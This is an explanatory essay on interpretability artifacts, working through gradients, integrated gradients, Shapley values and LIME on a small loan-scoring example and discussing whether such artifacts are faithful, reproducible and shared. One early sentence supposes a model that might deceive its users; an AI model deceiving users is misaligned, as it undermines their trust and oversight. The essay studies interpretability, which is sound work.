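# Feature attributions, counterfactual examples, influence functions and probes as explanations people can share

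## What is an explanation artifact, and what must hold for people to share one?

An explanation artifact is a fixed object, such as a coloured image or a ranked list, that somebody produces by examining a machine-learning model and that other people can then look at for themselves. For example, if a bank refuses a loan application based on a model's output, an analyst who has to account for the refusal could share any of four artifacts. A feature attribution is a copy of the application form with each field coloured to show how much it counted for or against the applicant. On an image or a text, the coloured version is called a saliency map. A counterfactual example is a nearly identical form that the model would have approved. The analyst could also rank past loans by how strongly each one shaped the model's output in this case, probably using an estimate called an influence function. If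 the model is a neural network, the analyst could report how well a small classifier, called a probe, recovers some fact about the applicant, such as age, from the numbers inside the network.

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, here the figures on the form, and returns an output, here a score. Researchers call the output a prediction even when it isn't a forecast. Training sets the parameters using many training examples, each of which pairs an input with the wanted output, such as an old application with a record of whether the borrower repaid. Most training relies on gradients. A gradient lists how fast a result changes in response to a small change in each of a set of numbers. In training, those numbers are the parameters and the result is the model's error. Several explanation methods instead make small changes to the input and measure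 how the output changes. A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers, and its activation at a layer is the vector of numbers it computes there for a given input.

### The loan model

The worked example in the following sections is a model small enough to check by hand:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt

Income and debt are both in thousands, and the bank approves any application with a score of 0 or above.

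| | Income | Debt | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 25 | 4 − 5 = −1 | refusal |
| The average applicant | 50 | 20 | 5 − 4 = +1 | approval |

This formula hardly needs an explanation, which makes it a useful example because readers can look at it and tell when an artifact misdescribes the loan model. Nobody can do that by looking at a large network. Probes need a different model, though, because this formula has no layers between input and output to examine.

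### Inspection and conversation

Interpretability is the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, divide it into inspective and agentic interpretability. In inspective interpretability, the researcher studies a passive model by measuring it, varying its inputs or examining its internals. All four of the analyst's objects come from this kind of work. In agentic interpretability, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind conversational assistants, explains itself over many turns of conversation, partly on its own initiative. It keeps track of what the user knows and where the user is confused, so that the user comes to understand the model better. Kim and colleagues compare it to a teacher whose success depends on what the student grasps. In one of their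 hypothetical cases, a chess program that plays better than any human works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then designs puzzles to address that gap.

They do not want conversation to replace inspection. Conversation needs a cooperative model and can miss important behaviour, so they expect inspective methods to fit better for high-stakes safety work on a model that might deceive its users. They also imagine researchers combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internals, then checking its answers against what the alterations reveal.

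Kim and colleagues consider an objection to their own proposal, that an explanation given as a conversation leaves nothing behind for people to look at together and agree on. They concede much of this. They write that inspective methods often produce a clear artifact that people can "share, critique, or use to reach consensus", because "the experience of the artifact is generally uniform across individuals". They answer that the model can write a summary report when the conversation ends.

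So Kim and colleagues concede the claim to their critics while making a different argument. They cite earlier work for every kind of artifact they mention, but none for the uniformity. That isn't a serious fault in a concession, but anyone who wants to rely on the claim has to find evidence elsewhere.

The contrast between an artifact and a conversational explanation is sound enough. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, point out that in a conversational explanation the user's own questions become part of the procedure. The result depends on the path the conversation took, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with another. Two loan officers who each questioned a model about the refusal would end up with different transcripts, whereas a coloured form is the same for everyone who reads it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) usefully distinguishes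 explanation as a product from explanation as a social process in which one person transfers knowledge to another. An artifact is only the product, and it is an open question whether it can do what the process does.

Kim and colleagues list as artifacts highlighted pixels, influential training data, examples, rules, probing results, and mechanisms (descriptions of the computation inside a network). Rules, typical examples and mechanisms fall outside the four kinds treated here. Counterfactual examples are not on their list, but they belong with the others. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "explanation artifact", puts what-if alternatives in the same table column as heatmaps and probe accuracy.

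### Five conditions

Kim and colleagues make the claim in only one sentence. For an artifact to bring people to a consensus about a model, at least five things would have to be true. This list is an interpretation of their remark and does not appear in their paper.

1. Two analysts who examine the same model on the same input obtain the same artifact.
2. The artifact is faithful, meaning that it describes accurately what the model computes.
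3. People who look at the artifact read it alike.
4. Once they have read it, they predict the model's outputs better than they did before.
5. It helps them settle a disagreement about the model.

Taken strictly, uniform experience covers only the condition that people read the artifact the same way. The other conditions must be established separately, because each can hold while the next fails.

Suppose the bank's software colours the income field red on every refused form and never colours the debt field. Any two analysts will get identical forms, but the forms will misrepresent the model, because the score also depends on debt. Now suppose an engineer fixes the software so that it colours both fields by a sound calculation. The form is now faithful to the model, but two officers can still interpret it differently. One takes the red on the debt field to mean that debt lowered this applicant's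 score, while the other takes it to mean that debt is the main factor in the model's scores for all applicants.

The bank could replace the colours with the sentence "Debt counted against this applicant", which is true and which everyone reads the same way. But the next applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 28, and an officer who knows only that debt counts against people cannot tell whether 28 is too much. The score is +0.4, so the bank approves. If both officers had the formula itself, they could predict every decision the model will produce. They might still disagree about whether the weight on debt comes from a batch of wrongly recorded old loans, because the formula doesn't show where its weights came from.

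An artifact on its own may not contain enough information for anyone to reproduce or check it. Chaduvula and colleagues propose sharing it in a packet with its context and some signal of its reliability. For a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT, the packet would hold the scores for individual words, the text with the model's label and confidence, and a measure of how stable the ranking of words is under small changes to the input. On that measure, where 1 means that the order does not change, they found 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network. The measure does not show whether two analysts who chose different methods would agree. But it would give analysts using the second model's word scores some warning that the order of the words is fragile, which they would not get from the coloured text alone.

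### Accurate, convincing and useful

People easily confuse the second condition, faithfulness, with plausibility, which is not one of the conditions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning.

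An explanation can help people even without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task. They admit the case is extreme, but the effect needs only some correlation between how sensible an explanation looks and how often the model is right. So meeting a later one of the five conditions does not prove that the earlier ones hold.

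How could anyone test for faithfulness, then? Asking people is no use, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They find that researchers' tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
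- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

The assumption of independence holds exactly for the loan model because its score is a sum, so an extra thousand of debt has the same effect whatever the applicant earns. It isn't guaranteed to hold for a neural network. The assumption about identical predictions seems less reliable. A bank could replace the formula with an enormous lookup table of the same scores, which would completely change the computation but leave every decision the same.

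Jacovi and Goldberg also think we should ask how faithful a method is, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input where the loss shows. The degree of faithfulness might also differ between models, tasks or regions of the input. This view seems right, and it makes the condition easier to meet. People discussing a heatmap need it to be accurate enough, for that model and for similar inputs, to bear on the question they are arguing about.

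*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps users do what they set out to do. For shared expectations of a model, the most important kind of utility is simulatability, which is how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of the model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output, as with the applicant who earns 60 and owes 28. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. For example, the bank could show an officer the refused application and ask what would happen with a debt of 22.

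Definitions of simulatability differ in whether they account for how well people predict a model's outputs without explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it as how well someone can predict the outputs with the explanations at hand. But a loan officer with years at the bank may predict nine decisions in ten with no explanation at all, so a high score wouldn't show that the coloured form helped. A better measure is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it, which Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to test. Participants studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The test also balanced cases that the model got right against cases it got wrong, because otherwise participants could have done well by working out the correct answer and assuming that the model would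 give it.

Their participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, also rated the quality of the explanations. The ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation. If that holds more widely, a group's approval of an artifact is poor evidence that its members have learned anything about the model from it.

Simulatability also has a limit. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the measure moves the focus from faithfulness inside the model to usefulness downstream. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a complete printout of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful, but no human reader could predict anything from it. Kim and colleagues still accept prediction as a test of their own proposal. They write that nobody can directly evaluate a person's mental model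 of a machine, so they suggest checking whether the person can predict how the machine will treat new examples.

### One person's understanding and a group's

The discussion so far concerns one reader at a time. If each of the two loan officers has privately worked out the formula, their expectations of the model are accurate and match. But if neither knows that the other has done it, each will keep double-checking the other's forecasts and treat every disagreement as a possible mistake about the model. From here on, shared understanding means that several people hold compatible and accurate expectations of the same model and know that they do.

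Research on conversation shows how people can supply that piece. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers only after he confirms the question. On their account, he had uttered the words but had not managed to ask her anything until then. People in conversation try to reach the point where they all believe the listeners have understood well enough for the purpose at hand, and they look for positive evidence of this, such as a nod or an answer that fits the question. A coloured form on a table provides no such evidence, so the people around the table have to provide it for one another by talking.

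If they do not, they may only appear to agree. *Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses a definition on which mutual understanding occurs when people "mutually infer they agree", and an inference can be mistaken. Software engineers have met this problem when writing specifications. *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (2020) relies on a scheme by Glinz and Fricker that separates true from false shared understanding, and explicit from implicit. The two officers who read the red debt field differently could easily end up with false shared understanding, with one thinking of this applicant, the other thinking of applicants in general, and both believing that they agree. Looking at the same sheet probably makes the mistake harder to catch, since neither sees a reason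 to ask.

People may also be able to share an explanation artifact without all interpreting it the same way. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that access to the same representation does not by itself give people a shared basis for action. But they also draw on older research on "boundary objects", things that let people cooperate while interpreting them differently, and note that team members need not all know the same things. They study teams that work with AI agents and describe their three cases as illustrative, so their argument applies to explanation artifacts only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable. An auditor might search the bank's ranked list of past loans for bad records while a loan officer uses it to find comparable customers, and neither needs to interpret it as the other does. They would need a common interpretation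 once the auditor proposed deleting the loan at the top of the list and the officer asked how that would change the model.

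## What does a feature attribution say, and how is it computed?

The colour on each field of the refused application represents a number. Researchers call the parts of an input that receive such numbers features. The loan application has two features, income and debt. In an image, the features may be pixels or larger patches, and in a text they may be words or sentences. There are several ways to calculate the numbers, and they measure different things, so two officers who want to agree on what the red on the debt field means have to know which method the analyst used.

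In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many differences between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as which reference input to compare with and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that every method involves such choices, so anyone who shares a heatmap should state them alongside it.

### The gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For the loan model, the gradient is 0.1 for income and −0.2 for debt. These are the two weights in the formula, so they are the same for every applicant.

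In a neural network the gradient differs from input to input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps for networks that sort images into classes such as "dog". If S(I) is the network's score for the class on an image I, then near a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

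The vector w holds one number for each pixel value, and a computer finds all of them in a single backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three gradients and drew it as brightness. A small change to a bright pixel would move the class score a lot, but the map doesn't show in which direction. Drawn this way, the loan form's debt field would be twice as bright as its income field, even though the two move the score in opposite directions.

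Maps of this kind tend to be noisy. The more familiar image heatmap, a smooth blob over part of a photograph, usually comes from a method called Grad-CAM. It works on a late layer of an image network, where the activations form a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that record patterns across the image. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid and averages it over the grid to get one weight. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids and keeps only the positive values, which removes evidence against the class. The result is as coarse as the layer it came from, and software enlarges it to fit the photograph.

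A more serious weakness of the gradient than noise is that it can be zero for a feature that affected the score. Suppose the bank's model counted income only up to 60. For an applicant who earns 100, the gradient for income would be zero because a small change in income would make no difference, even though income had added 6 points to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network for which the gradient has the same fault, and they regard it as disqualifying. If an input differs from a reference in only one feature and the outputs differ, they say that feature should get a nonzero number.

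### Integrated gradients

Their remedy is to choose a reference input, called the baseline, and to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the actual input. They call the method integrated gradients. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a model F, the attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the method multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input. For the applicant who earns 100, with a baseline income of zero, the gradient is 0.1 for the first 60% of the line and zero after that. The average is 0.06, and 0.06 × 100 gives the missing 6 points.

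The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and they advise checking that the total comes within about 5% of this difference. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tried the method on a language model that routes each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. Even with 200 points, the total was off by a median of 47%, because the choice of sub-networks changes abruptly along the line and gradients don't capture abrupt changes. Holding the choice fixed reduced the error to 17%.

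Integrated gradients attributions depend on the choice of baseline. In the loan model, with the average applicant as the baseline, income gets (40 − 50) × 0.1 = −1 and debt gets (25 − 20) × −0.2 = −1. These add up to −2, the gap between the applicant's score of −1 and the average applicant's +1. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, income gets 40 × 0.1 = +4 and debt gets 25 × −0.2 = −5. These add up to −1, the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's score of 0. Both calculations are correct, but income counts against the applicant in the first and in the applicant's favour in the second.

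Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. For images they use a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros, although they admit no real text corresponds to it. By their test, the bank should use as its baseline the applicant with no income and no debt, who scores exactly 0. That applicant is an odd person to compare a borrower with, and one the model would approve. The average applicant seems a more natural reference for someone asking why the bank turned them down when it lends to most people like them.

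The baseline also determines which features can receive a nonzero attribution. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. When the distance is zero, the attribution is zero, however strongly the model responds to the feature. For example, an applicant who earns exactly 50 would see an uncoloured income field under the average baseline, and black pixels in a photograph always get zero attribution under a black baseline.

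### Shapley values and absent features

Integrated gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the input together. The other common approach moves them one at a time. It comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. In this use the players are the features, and the payoff is the model's output. An analyst starts with every feature absent, adds the features in some order, and notes how much the output changes each time. The change is the feature's marginal contribution, and its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders:

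φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the N! orders in which one can add N features. For each order, S is the set of features that come before feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

Suppose an absent field takes the average applicant's figure. With both fields absent, the score is +1. Adding the applicant's income first lowers the score to 0, and then adding the debt lowers it to −1. Adding the debt first also lowers the score to 0, and then adding the income lowers it to −1. Each field contributes −1 in both orders, so each has a Shapley value of −1. If absent fields are set to zero instead, the same procedure gives +4 for income and −5 for debt.

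These match the results of integrated gradients because the loan model is a weighted sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that for such a model with independent features, the Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The two methods can give different results when features interact. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, a lender offers the smaller of the applicant's savings and the guarantor's savings. The applicant has 1 and the guarantor has 3, so the offer is 1, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the applicant's savings with the whole offer, because they are the smaller amount at every point on the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value is ½ for each person, because the savings added second get all the credit, and each person's savings are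 second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues generally prefer their own method but concede that the choice in this example is "somewhat subjective".

Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP, and it comes with a uniqueness proof. They consider explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. Within that class, only Shapley values meet three requirements together:

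- The numbers, plus a constant for the case where every feature is absent, add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, then its number doesn't go down.

The proof takes v as given, but most models can't run with a field left blank, so someone has to decide how to fill it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the known values. Because this is hard to estimate, they approximate it by treating the features as independent and filling the blank with values from other inputs, whether or not those values fit the known ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the first version of v conditional and the second interventional,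 and finds serious problems with both.

Suppose that, in the loan example, people with higher incomes borrow more, so that applicants who earn 40 owe 16 on average, and applicants who owe 25 earn 55 on average. Under the conditional meaning, someone who knows only the applicant's income expects a score of 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, and someone who knows only the debt expects 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. Averaging over the two orders now gives income −0.85 and debt −1.15, instead of −1 each.

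Kumar and colleagues show that conditional values also depend on whether the form records the same fact twice. If the bank lists the debt once in pounds and once in euros, income gets about −1.07 and each debt field gets about −0.47. Income has now overtaken the two debt fields combined, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. Conditional values can also credit a field that the model ignores, so a postcode where people tend to owe a lot could turn red on the form. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a stand-in for a sensitive characteristic, while others find it paradoxical.

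Interventional values never credit a field that has no effect on the output, but they come from running the model on inputs that could not exist. If the form had a third field for the ratio of debt to income, the software would test forms on which the ratio contradicts the other two fields. A model learns nothing about such forms in training, yet its behaviour on them would still affect the attribution. The interventional meaning is probably better for officers who want to know how the formula treated this applicant, as long as somebody checks for impossible combinations.

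### What the loan numbers license

Each of the six numbers supports a narrow claim, and a plausible-looking claim next to it is false.

| Calculation | Result | A claim it licenses | A claim it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, income | +0.1 | One thousand more in income would raise the score by 0.1 if debt stayed the same. | Income counted in this applicant's favour. |
| Gradient, debt | −0.2 | One thousand more in debt would lower the score by 0.2 if income stayed the same. | Debt is the main reason for this refusal. |
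| Against the average applicant, income | −1 | Earning 40 instead of 50 lowers the score by 1. | Income and debt have equal weight in the model. |
| Against the average applicant, debt | −1 | Owing 25 instead of 20 lowers the score by 1. | Paying off 10 would help no more than earning 10 extra. |
| Against zero, income | +4 | Earning 40 instead of nothing raises the score by 4. | The applicant has no need to earn more. |
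| Against zero, debt | −5 | Owing 25 instead of nothing lowers the score by 5. | The applicant must clear the whole debt to get approval. |

An officer with the zero-baseline form sees a green income field, and a colleague with the average-baseline form sees a red one. They could argue for a long time about whether the applicant's income was a problem, but they would quickly resolve it if each form showed its baseline. The first form compares the applicant with a person who earns nothing, and the second with a person who earns 50. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution's assumptions.

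The six numbers describe the model's score and are not advice to the applicant. The applicant needs one more point, which means earning 10 more or owing 5 less. We can work this out from the gradient only because this model's gradient is the same everywhere. With a more complicated model, the gradient at the applicant's current figures might not hold for changes that large. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attributions as causal effects, which most of them are not without further assumptions about how the data came about. An applicant who borrows to buy a car for a better-paid job changes both income and debt at once. The −0.2 means that the model lowers an applicant's score for debt, not that debt makes people default.

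### LIME

Gradients require access to the inside of a model. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, requires only the ability to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and they already described explanations as "textual or visual artifacts". The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
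2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of parts.

The linear model g is called a local surrogate. LIME looks for the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

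In this formula, x is the original input and z is an altered copy. The list z′ marks each part of the input as kept (1) or removed (0) in the copy. The complex model's output is f(z), and g(z′) is the surrogate's approximation of it. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. The lasso, a regression technique that drives most coefficients to zero, selects the few parts that g can use. An ordinary least-squares fit then sets the coefficients of those parts, which are the attribution.

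For the loan model, suppose that removing a field means replacing it with the average applicant's figure. The four possible copies score −1 with both fields kept, 0 with only one kept, and +1 with neither. A surrogate that starts at +1 and subtracts 1 for each kept field fits all four perfectly, so LIME gives −1 and −1, like the Shapley calculation with the same reference. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression, without its limit on the number of parts, returns the Shapley values for any model if the weights strongly favour copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing.

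With other weights it generally doesn't, and for a complex model no linear surrogate is likely to fit all the copies. The result then depends on which copies the program happened to draw, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists instability between repeated runs among the method's known faults. The surrogate also can't express anything that its parts don't capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the label.

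### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an early experiment in which people looked at the same artifacts and changed their minds about a model. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. It was meant to tell wolves from huskies, but they trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

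The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

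| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change was large and in the right direction. But there was no comparison group that only looked at the ten photographs a second time, and some students might have spotted the snow that way. Almost half had already named it, although all of them had guessed at other patterns too. The students answered individually and converged on the same view because they had seen the same patches, without having to persuade anyone or settle a dispute. Snow is also easy to recognise in a highlighted patch, and an experienced student would know at once why it is a bad way to identify a wolf.

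*LIMEtree* (2020) uses the husky picture to show how much the removal step matters. One common way to remove a patch is to fill it with its own average colour. A patch of snow then becomes an off-white tile that still looks like snow, so the model's output may hardly change, and the explanation becomes unreliable. In the original experiment, the classifier almost certainly relied on snow, because Ribeiro and colleagues built it that way and its behaviour on the 60 other photographs confirmed it. An analyst with an unfamiliar model has no such confirmation and could reach a different conclusion by changing the fill colour.

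In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues measured agreement more directly. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94% right on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a fresh set of web pages. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. The researchers asked online workers with no background in machine learning to mark which highlighted words the classifier should not use. Workers who saw posts that a selection procedure had chosen for variety marked about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers marked 174 of these, and all of them marked 68. Classifiers retrained without the marked words did better on the fresh pages. This is encouraging, but the workers could agree that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion without understanding the classifier.

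### Attribution for generated text

Unlike the examples so far, a language model that writes text has many outputs to explain. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. An analyst can apply any of the methods above to each choice separately. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that does this with gradients, integrated gradients or occlusion (hiding a token and measuring the effect) and shows the result as a heatmap of input tokens against output tokens. For a 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt, the full heatmap would have 250,000 cells for the prompt tokens alone. So analysts need to decide which output to explain, which parts of the input can receive credit, and how large those parts should be.

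Nguyen shows how much the first two decisions matter. A model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If we ask which tokens helped the model predict "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely. The credit goes to "black" if we instead ask which part of the prompt accounts for "noir", holding the earlier French words fixed. Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients. When every token was eligible, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution on average, and the user's question received 25%. When Nguyen excluded the model's own words, only about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

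Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading a map that explains the prediction of the next word as if it explained the influence of the prompt. Suppose a model makes up a fact while summarising a document, and the map gives most of the credit to the summary's own preceding words. An engineer who concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error commits this fallacy, because the map explains only the next-word prediction, and a passage in the document may still have misled the model. Nguyen proposes that analysts state five things with every attribution: the quantity they explain, what they hold fixed, the target output, how the model generates its text, and which features can receive credit.

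Restricting credit to the prompt causes a different problem when a model reasons in steps. Suppose a prompt contains an applicant's figures and the bank's approval rule. The model writes "The score is −1" and then "The bank refuses". The figures account for 80% of the influence on the first sentence, and the rule for 20%. The first sentence accounts for 90% of the influence on the second, and the rule directly accounts for the other 10%. An attribution that counts only direct influence from the prompt would credit the refusal entirely to the rule. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the influence back through the intermediate text. The figures then get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the rule gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over direct attribution. To make the shares add up to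 100%, they set negative influences to zero, so a sentence that pushed the model towards approval would look irrelevant.

The remaining decision is how large a unit of text to score. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to whole sentences. It deletes random sets of sentences from the documents in the model's context, measures how probable the original answer remains, and fits a sparse linear surrogate. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method needs few trials. One example used 32 altered versions of a text with 98 sentences.

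They also distinguish contributive attributions, which identify the sentences that caused the model to write a statement, from corroborative attributions, which identify the sentences that support it, as a citation does. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a contributive attribution should highlight the misread sentence, while a corroborative one may highlight nothing. ContextCite produces contributive attributions, so a highlighted sentence is not evidence that the statement is true.

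MExGen, the framework introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), uses units of different sizes within one explanation. It first scores whole sentences, then breaks the few most important ones into phrases or words. It also works on commercial models that return only text. LIME and SHAP need a number to explain, so MExGen uses the similarity between the model's original text and the text it writes after each deletion. To limit computation, its version of LIME makes perhaps ten altered copies per unit and removes only a few units at a time, and its version of SHAP uses only combinations of neighbouring units.

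More recent work has mostly used larger units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues for sentences on linguistic grounds, since a single token is ambiguous and a sentence expresses a complete thought. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) traces a model's response back to whole paragraphs of its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Raw shares would be hard to interpret, so the paper subtracts the share each paragraph gets when the user makes a neutral request. The relevant paragraph's share was higher than under the neutral request in every case. The neutral request is a baseline, like the average applicant in the loan example, and choosing a different one could change the shares.

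Larger units make an attribution easier to take in, but they hide which words within the unit mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners attributions for sentences alone and for sentences with some phrases picked out, and found no significant preference between the two. But preference may be the wrong test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* put MExGen's results into words and found that sentences helped a second language model predict the explained model's answers far more than single tokens did.

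## Do attributions of the same prediction agree, and do they describe the model?

Two analysts who explain the same refusal with the same method and settings ought to get the same coloured form. They will if they use the plain gradient, because its calculation involves no randomness, but they may not if they use LIME.

### Repeated runs of LIME

LIME generates its altered copies at random, so it fits its surrogate to slightly different data on every run. These small differences can change which features the explanation shows, because the lasso adds features to the surrogate one at a time, always choosing the one that best matches what the surrogate doesn't yet account for. When two features are nearly tied, the choice depends on the random draw. In the loan model, income and debt are exactly tied, since both get −1 against the average applicant. If the analyst told LIME to show only one field,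 the form would give income as the reason in about half the runs and debt in the other half.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) showed that LIME can explain the same prediction differently each time it is run. The researchers used a standard dataset of 569 breast tumours, with 30 measurements each, to train a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. They then ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, with 1,000 altered copies per run and a limit of five features. Only three features came up consistently, and their order varied between runs.

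LIME's explanations were much less consistent for a network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. The network takes 25 variables at 24 points in time, so LIME has 600 features to choose from. For two patients, Zhou and colleagues compared the top five features from 20 runs. Any two runs typically shared only one or two of them.

S-LIME, the proposed remedy, checks each feature before selecting it. If a new set of copies might put the runner-up ahead, the program makes more copies and starts again. With up to 10,000 copies, the first four features for the tumour were the same in all 20 runs, while the fifth still alternated between two measurements of nearly equal weight. More copies can't separate two features that matter equally, so the program needs a limit on the number of copies. On the one-field loan form, it would reach that limit and then pick a field at random.

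Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the program's random generator, takes less computation. Analysts who share the seed, the software and the settings will get identical forms, which is all the first of the five conditions requires. But another seed would have been equally valid, and the form doesn't show that its contents would have been different. If the shared seed produces a form that lists income, every officer at the bank will see income given as the reason, and none will learn that debt counted equally. Running a hundred seeds and printing how often each field appeared would be more informative.

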